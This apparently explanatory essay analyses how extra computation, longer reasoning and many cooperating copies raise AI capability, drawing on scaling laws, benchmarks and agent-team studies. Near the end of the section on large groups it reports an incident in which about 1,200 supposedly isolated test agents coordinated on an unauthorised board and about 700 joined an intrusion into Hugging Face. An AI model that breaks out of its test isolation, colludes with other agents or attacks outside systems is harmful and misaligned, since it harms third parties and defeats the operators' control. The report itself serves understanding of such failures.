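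The extra computation goes partly into a larger model and partly into more training text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a 7,000-fold increase should go into about 640 times as many parameters and 11 times as much text. The Chinchilla researchers concluded that both should grow about equally, which here means by a factor of about 84 each. A model with 84 times as many parameters needs 84 times as much computation for every token it writes, so the site can run far fewer instances of it. Its top speed would also be about a ninth as high, by Erdil's square-root rule.

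A wider model with fewer layers might recover some of the speed. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. By their scaling law, making up that 3% takes a little less than twice the training computation, which seems well worth it to have an eighth as many layers. But these were small models, and loss may not measure everything that depth contributes to reasoning.

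The 2020 exponent is now largely of historical interest. It describes models trained only to predict text, so it doesn't measure the gains from later stages of training, in which developers train models on selected examples and reward them for succeeding at tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that these stages have begun to use as much computation as text prediction, or more.

### From loss to ability

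Judging by past models, a 36% cut in loss can mean a very large gain in ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 operations to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, about 10,000 times as many. GPT-2 often lost track of what it was writing about, while GPT-4 could pass many professional exams. Some of this gain came from better algorithms, which the paper estimates contributed a further factor of about 80.

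Loss is a poor guide to ability because it averages over every token. Many tokens are easy to predict, and others, such as a stranger's surname, are nearly impossible. A digit that determines whether a calculation is right has the same weight in the average as a comma. Small gains in accuracy can also compound over a long task. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing ten steps without an error from 35% to 90%. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparently sudden jumps in ability may come from the way researchers score the tests.

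Benchmarks measure ability more directly. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain examined models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose by about 17 points, though with much more scatter. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a single benchmark can be used to measure progress over only a few tenfold increases in computation.

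Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Their formula assumes that a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

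Comparing models within the same family gives a rough estimate of how much size adds to the index. Meta trained the models within each of its Llama families on about the same amount of text, so training computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

| Comparison | Increase in size | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
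|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10 times | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 5 |

The gains shrink as the models grow, perhaps partly because the amount of training text stayed the same. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either the model or the data grew without the other. The scores are also noisy, since Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters scored slightly below the version with 13 billion.

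The best models have improved faster than the rate in the last row of the table. Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is 14 points per tenfold increase. A 7,000-fold increase is 3.8 tenfold steps, which would add 54 points at this rate but only 18 at the table's rate. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 24 points, so the site's full hardware might add between three-quarters of that gap and a little over twice the gap.

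Reaching the higher figure requires better algorithms as well as more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that computation and algorithms complement each other, so nobody can extrapolate far from gains in just one. Someone who bought 7,000 times as many chips but trained with today's methods should expect less than 54 points.

Whether these returns count as diminishing depends on how capability is measured. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points to a model's capability score, so each extra point takes more compute than the last. Ho and colleagues also compared these scores with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to their fitted curve, a year of steady progress at the frontier lets models complete tasks about 7.6 times as long. If effective compute grows tenfold in that year, task length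 grows nearly as fast. Most of the tasks compared involve software, and the fit is a correlation, so it may not hold for other work or for much more capable models.

### Thinking longer about each problem

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in a single pass. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, each new token can build on the ones before it. The model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Independent attempts at the same problem don't build on one another in this way.

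Epoch AI's index allows a fairly clean comparison between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, both released in July 2025 with 235 billion parameters. The version trained to reason at length scored 144.8 and the ordinary one 139.0. That gain of nearly six points is slightly more than Llama 3.1's gain per tenfold increase at the top of its range. Across the industry, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year among models that reason at length and by 6 among those that don't. But companies have concentrated their best efforts on reasoning models, so longer thinking may not account for all of that difference.

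Once a model already reasons at length, adding more computation seems to help less. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which spend more computation on each answer. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. Frontier models improve by 14 points a year, so those gains equal about one week and eleven weeks of progress, respectively. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 and its Pro version overlap, and OpenAI does not publish how much extra computation the Pro versions use.

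Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems and then varied how long it reasoned. To shorten the reasoning, their software cut it off and made the model answer. To lengthen it, the software kept the model from stopping and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the extra reasoning raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and extending the reasoning too often could leave the model repeating itself in a loop.

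OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) had reported a more encouraging result, in which the o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent thinking. Together, the two results suggest that accuracy grows roughly logarithmically with computation until the model can no longer use the extra steps, and then levels off. Where it levels off probably depends on the model's training and on the problem. A model that has learned to work on a problem for days should gain more from its tenth hour of thinking than the small model in *s1* would.

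A faster machine can use its speed to think more about a problem and answer it better, but quality rises slowly with speed if the gains are logarithmic. A machine that thinks 52 times as fast can write 52 times as many tokens before a deadline, which is about 1.7 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase let it solve another 10% of a set of problems, the extra speed would let it solve another 17%.

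Genewein and colleagues point out that very large models may leave less computation for longer thinking. With the same computation, a model with 84 times as many parameters can write only an eighty-fourth as many tokens, which may be too few for a hard problem. Developers can ease this conflict by training a model on the results of long thinking, so that it later reaches the same answers faster. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way. It searched for good moves while playing against itself, learned from the results, and then searched again using what it had learned. This method works best where a system can easily check the answer, as it can at the end of a game.

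### What brain size suggests

The human brain is a little over three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and this modest increase in size seems to have accompanied an enormous gain in intelligence. In a 2023 interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, the researcher Carl Shulman compared this to the scaling of AI models. He described the human brain as largely an enlarged primate brain with a longer childhood in which to learn, which corresponds to a larger model with more training. Other species did not evolve the same way because large brains use a lot of energy, and a long childhood is of little benefit to an animal that will probably die young. Human ancestors benefited more from both because they had tools and language.

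If Shulman is right, human intelligence evolved without a new kind of brain, and AI developers may be able to build models much more capable than people using the kind they already have. A data centre could also provide a far larger increase than the threefold growth in brain size from apes to people, giving a model hundreds of times as many parameters.

But brain size may explain less of the difference between chimpanzees and humans than the comparison suggests. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, three times as much computation lowers a language model's loss by about 5%, which hardly seems enough to explain the difference between a chimpanzee and a mathematician. Evolution also had millions of years to change the wiring of human ancestors' brains. Even among animals, size alone does not determine intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's.

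Culture probably explains much of the rest. A person who grew up without language or teaching would not invent algebra, and most of what separates an engineer from an ape took thousands of years to accumulate. Language models already train on what people have written, so they have had this benefit, and the next threefold increase in their size may not bring a similar leap.

Brain volume is only weakly correlated with intelligence test scores among people, but that is compatible with a large effect of size. A review of 88 studies by Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of about 0.24, which means that volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. However, human brains differ so little in size that we can't infer much from this about the effect of a threefold difference. If a typical difference between people is about 10% of brain volume, the correlation implies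 that a brain 10% larger goes with a score about 3.6 points higher. Tripling a brain's size takes between eleven and twelve increases of 10%, which would come to about 40 points if the pattern continued. There is no good reason to trust such a long extrapolation, and the correlation doesn't show that size causes the higher scores.

### Limits on one very large model

Data may limit the size of a model before hardware does. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will use up the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people. The Chinchilla researchers' rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so this much text would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, or about two years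 with the example site running at a third of its peak rate.

Developers can extend the supply of training data by reusing text, adding images and video, and training on material that models generate. Training today's models on their own output can make them worse, but Genewein and colleagues think simulations and interactive tasks might provide good data, especially once models are more capable.

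Moving data between chips sets another limit. In each training step, the system processes a batch of text, works out how to adjust the parameters and applies the changes before starting the next step. Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing the batch beyond a certain size adds little. That size was one to two million tokens for their largest models, and it rises as the loss falls. Their formula gives about 16 million tokens at a loss of 1.7. Divided among the site's roughly 500,000 GPUs, a batch that large would give each GPU the equivalent of 32 tokens of work before it had to exchange results with the others. As more GPUs work on one model, they spend a larger share of their time on communication.

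Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated that chips in a three-month training run begin to lose a significant share of their time to data movement above about 10^28 operations. Above about 10^31, they estimated, the run becomes infeasible even if the developer accepts very poor efficiency. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could raise both limits.

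In three months at a third of its peak rate, the example site could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, which is within a factor of about three of the point where training efficiency starts to fall. The sites that Epoch AI expects around the end of 2027 could reach that point. The outer limit is a thousand times higher. The later stages of training may be less restricted, because racks can run many practice tasks separately and share the results less often.

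Some researchers think human-level intelligence needs a much larger model than today's. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, compare the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses with the roughly 10^12 parameters of the largest current models. Because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, they suggest human-level intelligence might take 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or 10^21. They also argue that ordinary computers could not practically run a model with 10^18 parameters, because reading all of them once at a trillion bits a second would take 90 days.

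A data centre can do better than that argument implies, because its hundreds of thousands of GPUs read their own memory at the same time. At 8 terabytes a second each, they could together read 10^18 bytes in about a quarter of a second, but their memory holds less than a tenth that many bytes. A model with 10^15 parameters would fit easily, filling about 75 racks at one byte per parameter.

The example site could run a model a thousand times larger than today's largest long before anyone could train one by current methods. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would require 20,000 trillion tokens, nearly 70 times the estimated stock of public text. It would also require 1.2 × 10^32 operations, which is beyond Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's outer limit and would take the site about 9,000 years. Designs that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less computation.

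### How much room there is above human level

None of these limits shows that human intelligence is close to a maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to define one in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave every possible agent π a score between zero and one:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including the agent's goal. V is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments count for more. The agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a computable system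 can approach it.

On this measure, the human level is not special. Hutter doubted that people are near the top, though he could not rule it out. His examples show that the room for improvement depends on the task. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), more computing power cannot improve on a player who never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it would take far too long to compute, so players can keep improving without reaching it. The real world is much richer than chess and may leave far more room for improvement.

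Genewein and colleagues note that the theory sets a maximum on how efficiently any system, even an ideal mind, can learn from data, averaged over all these environments. A larger machine cannot deduce facts that its observations do not contain.

The theory is also little guide to how much more hardware helps in practice. Some programs approach AIXI's score as they get more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues concede that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. In chess, for example, a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a search that tries everything needs 30 times as much computation for each further move it looks ahead. With 7,000 times as much computation, it could look fewer than three moves further ahead. A program that could reliably narrow the 30 moves down to the best three could look about three times as far ahead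 on the original hardware.

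## What many copies working together can do

Extra hardware can also run more copies of an existing mind. The copies can all attempt the same problem, so that only one has to succeed, or they can divide a large task into parts. They can also share what each has learned, which identical programs can do much more completely than people can.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and uses the result to choose the next one.

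### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds one time in a million, and each of the example site's 1.4 million instances makes one attempt, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

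Someone then has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Picking one of 1,000 answers at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, which is no better than making one attempt. A majority vote helps if the right answer is the most common one, but at a success rate of 0.1% it almost never will be. Even a checker that wrongly accepted only 1% of bad answers would pass about ten of them for every good one.

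The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model may all fail on the same problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a tenth of the problems in a set, and never solves the rest because they need an idea that every copy lacks. Its average success rate is 0.1%, and from that average the formula predicts that a thousand attempts at each problem would solve 63% of the set. They would actually solve about 10%, and further attempts would add nothing.

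Mathematics is a good place to test repeated attempts because software can check a proof. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős. He chose 68 unsolved conjectures from it that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI then asked five models to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

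Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* also describes less systematic attempts by Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to its setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Conjecture (number on Bloom's site) | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
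| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Repeated attempts probably helped with problems 548 and 571. At a success rate of one in three, three attempts have a 70% chance of at least one success. But both solutions cost more than $300, so the larger budgets helped too.

The 172 failures are harder to interpret. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, about 17 should have succeeded. If the chance was 1%, 172 straight failures would happen about 18% of the time, so a rate that low is quite possible. At that rate, a hundred attempts at each conjecture might solve more than half of them. The rate could also be zero for most of the conjectures. Epoch AI spent very roughly $1,100 per attempt, so a hundred attempts at all 56 would cost about $6 million, which is a lot for a research organisation but very little for the owner of a $35.8 billion site.

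At least some of the remaining conjectures were later solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. It is unclear how much of this success came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

Companies seldom disclose how many attempts a result took. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find its ten solutions at roughly $2,000, less than a hundredth of what Epoch AI spent to get five. But OpenAI's figure covers only the problems in the announcement, and it uses the prices of an older model that cost about half as much as Astra.

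Answers written in Lean are easy to check but harder to produce. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the argument took 18 pages, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it could not formalise within its budget. Most other work has no comparable checker, so a data centre could write a thousand business plans overnight and its owner might still need years to find out which one works.

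### Dividing the work

Copies can finish a task sooner by each doing a different part of it, but only if the task can be divided. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely this limits machines with many processors, and the same reasoning applies to workers of any kind.

Say that one worker finishes a task in one unit of time, and that N workers can share a fraction f of the work equally. The remaining fraction, 1 − f, consists of steps that each depend on the one before, so it takes as long as it did with one worker. The total time is then:

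time = (1 − f) + f ÷ N

The speed-up is the original time, 1, divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N)

As N grows, f ÷ N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f). If 95% of a task is divisible, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, however many copies work on it.

| Divisible share of the task | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
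| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If 95% of a task can be divided among copies, a hundred copies would finish it about 17 times as fast as one copy. Using all 1.4 million copies at the example site would raise that only to about 20 times.

Even this is optimistic, because Amdahl's law assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose that each additional copy adds 0.01% of the time one copy would take alone, perhaps because a coordinator has to read its report. On the task that is 95% divisible, the fastest team would then have about 97 copies and work 14 times as fast as one. A team of 1,000 would be only about seven times as fast, because reading reports would take up most of its time.

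Amdahl's law limits how much sooner one task can finish, but not how many tasks a data centre can do. If 100 copies get nearly all the available speed-up on one task, 1.4 million copies can work on 14,000 such tasks at once. The speed-up from teamwork also multiplies each copy's own speed, so if each copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a 20-fold speed-up from teamwork makes the team 1,000 times as fast as one person. Dividing a project that is too large for any single context also helps with memory, since each copy needs to hold only its own part.

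People may be the slow sequential part of a project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a long list of decisions, some of which are new to the AI and need human judgement. As long as a fixed share of the decisions is new, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, even if better agents reduce the amount needed for each task. If a person has to make or review 5% of the work and cannot go any faster, no number of copies can make the whole project more than 20 times as fast. This is a simplified theoretical model, and the share of work that needs a person will probably fall as AI systems improve.

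### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and a final step simply joined their answers. The others used a central coordinator, debate among equals, or a mixture of the two. The researchers tested these five arrangements on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

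The results below are averaged across models and given relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 35% to 63% is a gain of about 81%.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

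Agents could divide financial analysis well because they could study different documents at the same time. In Minecraft, a lone agent typically looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had useful work to do. The other two used up budget and produced messages that other agents had to read.

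Splitting the budget explains part of the loss, since each team member had fewer steps. The experiment kept total computation fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when an owner adds more. The independent teams also had no way to compare their answers or reject bad ones. They came last in web research and in Minecraft, but a reliable checker might have changed that.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. They attribute this to the overhead of coordination, which outweighs the gain when there is little room for improvement. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because a score of 35% can nearly triple while a score of 63% can rise by at most 59%. Their formula predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they had held back to test it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

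Later studies gave teams more computation than a single agent and found more consistent gains. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams wrote better programs than a single agent but cost more and took longer. The single agent used its tools about 20 times per task, and the teams used theirs 44 to 140 times. A team was faster when its leader did not have to wait for the workers, but with little guidance its score fell by about six points. The leader often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished.

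*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in its web development tasks, the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use does not measure the quality of the results, which could still be better with a larger team. Genewein and colleagues cite several studies of using more tokens to finish a task sooner, including the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (2026). According to their summary, how much time the extra tokens save depends on how well the task divides and how the group is organised.

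When there are more agents than one team can use, splitting them into several teams may work better. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each task 100 agents and used a checker to score the results. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

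Dividing 100 agents into ten teams of ten can produce a better result than using them as one large team or as 100 lone agents, because the smaller teams gain from both division of labour and repeated attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that lone agents score 50 on average, teams of ten score 65 and a team of 100 scores 70, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each case. The best of 100 attempts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. The best lone agent would therefore score about 75 and the best team of ten about 80, while the team of 100, with only one attempt, would have an expected score of 70. Repeated attempts help only if something can identify the best result.

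### Large groups in practice

The largest groups have worked on projects that either are easy to divide or have a clear goal. One project was the port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Genewein and colleagues give its size as 500,000 lines of code. About 50 AI workflows ran in parallel and finished in 11 days, or roughly 900 lines a day for each workflow. A port is close to ideal for dividing up, because agents can translate many files separately and check the new program's behaviour against the old one's. Designing a new program of the same size would involve many more decisions that affect the whole program.

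OpenAI used a far larger group in 2026 to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group that produced the proof had around ten thousand agents running at once, and they could message one another. Researchers still did some of the coordination by choosing which version of the problem each group worked on, moving agents between problems and passing insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how many of the ten thousand were needed.

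Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of one to a hundred agents on tasks lasting 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. Anthropic's internal platform has 30,000 agents, but that total is little evidence of how many can usefully share one job.

*Avalon-M1* also fits a power law to the output of agent organisations, a method that researchers have used to study how cities grow:

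output = constant × N^β

If β is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the output. β was below 1 for code and above 1 for public messages, so larger organisations wrote less code and sent more public messages per agent. If β were 0.8 for code, for example, ten times as many agents would write about six times as much code.

Agents can also start to coordinate without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise around a shared aim without a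 human manager, and that an operator cannot assume agents are working separately just because the test was designed that way. It does not measure how much the agents gained from working together.

### Pooling what each copy learns

People in an organisation learn a great deal that their colleagues never find out. An engineer who spends a year on a difficult machine can write a manual or train a successor, but neither will pass on most of what the engineer knows. When the engineer leaves, the organisation loses the rest.

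Copies of a model can share experience in three ways. The simplest is text, such as notes or a full record of what an agent did and what happened. Other instances can read it straight away, though it takes up space in their context.

Developers can also train the model on those records and then copy the updated parameters to every instance. The knowledge no longer takes up any context, and a new instance has it from the start.

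The most direct way is for instances to combine their learning signals during training. After each instance works through its own examples, the computer calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that indicates how to change it to do better on those examples. The system averages the gradients and gives every instance the same update:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient

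A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand different problems, and after a shared update each copy has learned something from all of them. This works because the copies are identical, so the millionth parameter in one corresponds to the millionth parameter in every other. The synapses in two people's brains don't correspond in this way, so one person's learning cannot simply be added to another's.

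Copies of a model can exchange far more data than people can. For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient stored at 16 bits per number takes up two terabytes. The links within one example rack can carry 130 terabytes a second, so they can move the full gradient in a fraction of a second. A person who talked at 150 words a minute through a 40-hour week would produce about two megabytes of text, a millionth as much data as the gradient. This comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, because much of a gradient is redundant and a sentence can convey a lot to someone who already understands the subject.

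There are limits to how much copies can gain by sharing what they learn. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so instances in use today share what they learn mainly through text until the next round of training. Training on new tasks can also make a model worse at old ones. Averaging gradients from more instances eventually adds little, as Kaplan and colleagues found with large batches, because many of the examples provide the same information.

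Genewein and colleagues point out that watching someone else make a decision may not be enough to learn how to make it. Suppose one agent leaves a file alone because it has read a private warning. Another agent that sees only the action might learn to ignore such files in general. Unless the record includes whatever the first agent knew, the second may learn the wrong lesson.

### What organisations lose in communication

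Communication gets harder as an organisation grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 10,000 form about 50 million. People in a large organisation can't all talk to one another, so managers summarise what they hear and pass it up. If each manager passed on 80% of what mattered, about a third of it would get through five levels.

Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives to need fewer levels of hierarchy because their members can exchange information quickly. They suggest that an AI chief executive might, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. Central planning could then work at sizes where human organisations have to delegate, although Genewein and colleagues also consider markets in which agents trade services.

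An AI executive would still have to fit everything it was told into its context. If 10,000 agents each sent it a 500-token report, it would receive five million tokens, about 40 times the length of the 128,000-token contexts that Davies and colleagues modelled. It could divide the reading among copies of itself, but the copies would then have to tell one another what they had read.

Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in small teams. A single agent has access to everything it has done, but members of a team learn about one another's work only through messages, which leave things out. They cite a finding that agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Copies with identical parameters also have this problem, because the information they hold starts to differ as soon as they read different things.

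Copying AI agents removes one large obstacle to expanding a team, which is the time spent training new members. Fred Brooks, who managed software projects at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to stop and teach the newcomers. An agent that has spent a day studying a large program can be copied 50 times with its context intact, and every copy will know the program as well as the original.

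### The price of having identical workers

Identical copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 5% of its reports. A reviewer with unrelated weaknesses who caught 90% of those mistakes would cut the error rate to 0.5%. If the reviewer was a copy that missed everything the author had missed, the rate would stay at 5%. Real copies probably fall in between, since a model often catches errors on a second reading that it missed while writing.

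Human groups also gain from combining different knowledge, as when a biologist works with a statistician. Genewein and colleagues note that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. The specialists in such a group are often the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a group can become more than the sum of its members.

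The Erdős results are a little evidence that copies can think differently. Astra solved three of the conjectures more than once, for a total of 12 solutions. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought these contained seven distinct arguments: three among the six solutions to number 74, three among the four to number 126, and one that appeared in both solutions to number 1. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can diverge early and produce different arguments. But variety on problems the model can solve does not show that its copies will differ on problems it can't solve.

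An owner can add variety by giving the copies different information, mixing models from several companies, or training some copies as specialists. A company could train one copy in tax law and another in chemistry, then make thousands of each. But the two groups would no longer have the same parameters, so they could not simply average their gradients. They would have to use text to share much of what they learned, as people do.

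## How far extra thinking turns into results in the world

A machine that thinks faster, thinks better or runs as thousands of copies may still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that advanced AI could do, Amodei asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding one unit of an input while the other inputs stay the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. He thinks we should likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

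Amodei rejects two extreme answers. One is that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific and practical problem within days, which ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that it would add very little, because data and social factors already limit progress. He says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could also direct work in the real world. The range between the extremes is wide, and where a given task falls depends on what it needs besides intelligence.

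### What thinking cannot replace

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, and Genewein and colleagues list six limits on any superintelligence. Both lists include the laws of physics, the pace of the physical world and missing data. Amodei adds chaotic systems and human constraints, such as laws and habits. Genewein and colleagues add the time and energy needed to move matter, the difficulty of some computations, and logic. The table combines the two lists, but most of the examples do not come from either source.

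| Limit | More thinking could | More thinking could not |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Design a chip that wastes less energy | Get a radio reply from Mars in under six minutes |
| Real time | Choose the most informative experiment to run next | Find out this month whether a drug is safe over ten years |
| Moving matter | Plan a factory so that builders rarely wait for parts | Put the factory up overnight |
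| Missing data | Notice a new use for a well-known bacterial mechanism | Choose between theories of particle physics that fit the existing data equally well |
| Chaos | Improve tomorrow's weather forecast | Forecast the weather on a given day next year |
| Hard computations | Find a good delivery route with a thousand stops | Try every possible 256-bit encryption key |
| Logic | Prove a difficult theorem | Write a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
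| Human constraints | Design a drug trial that needs fewer patients | Make patients volunteer for it |

Some of these limits matter much less in practice than they seem to. The theory of hard computations mostly concerns worst cases and exact answers, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. They also concede that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The limits rule out omnipotence, but few disagreements about superintelligence are about whether it would be omnipotent.

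The time real-world processes take, missing data and human constraints are likely to matter much sooner. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and trials. Thinking a hundred times faster would save just under two years. Better thinking could save more. If wiser choices halved the time spent on laboratory work and trials, the drug would take about six years at normal thinking speed and about four with the faster thinking.

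Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. For example, it might develop a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals, or work out how to build a larger particle accelerator sooner. The laws of physics would still apply, and some of the other limits would shrink but not disappear.

He is most optimistic about biology. In his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, arguably drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He gives three main reasons:

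- A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial mechanism behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts, so resources were probably not what held them back.

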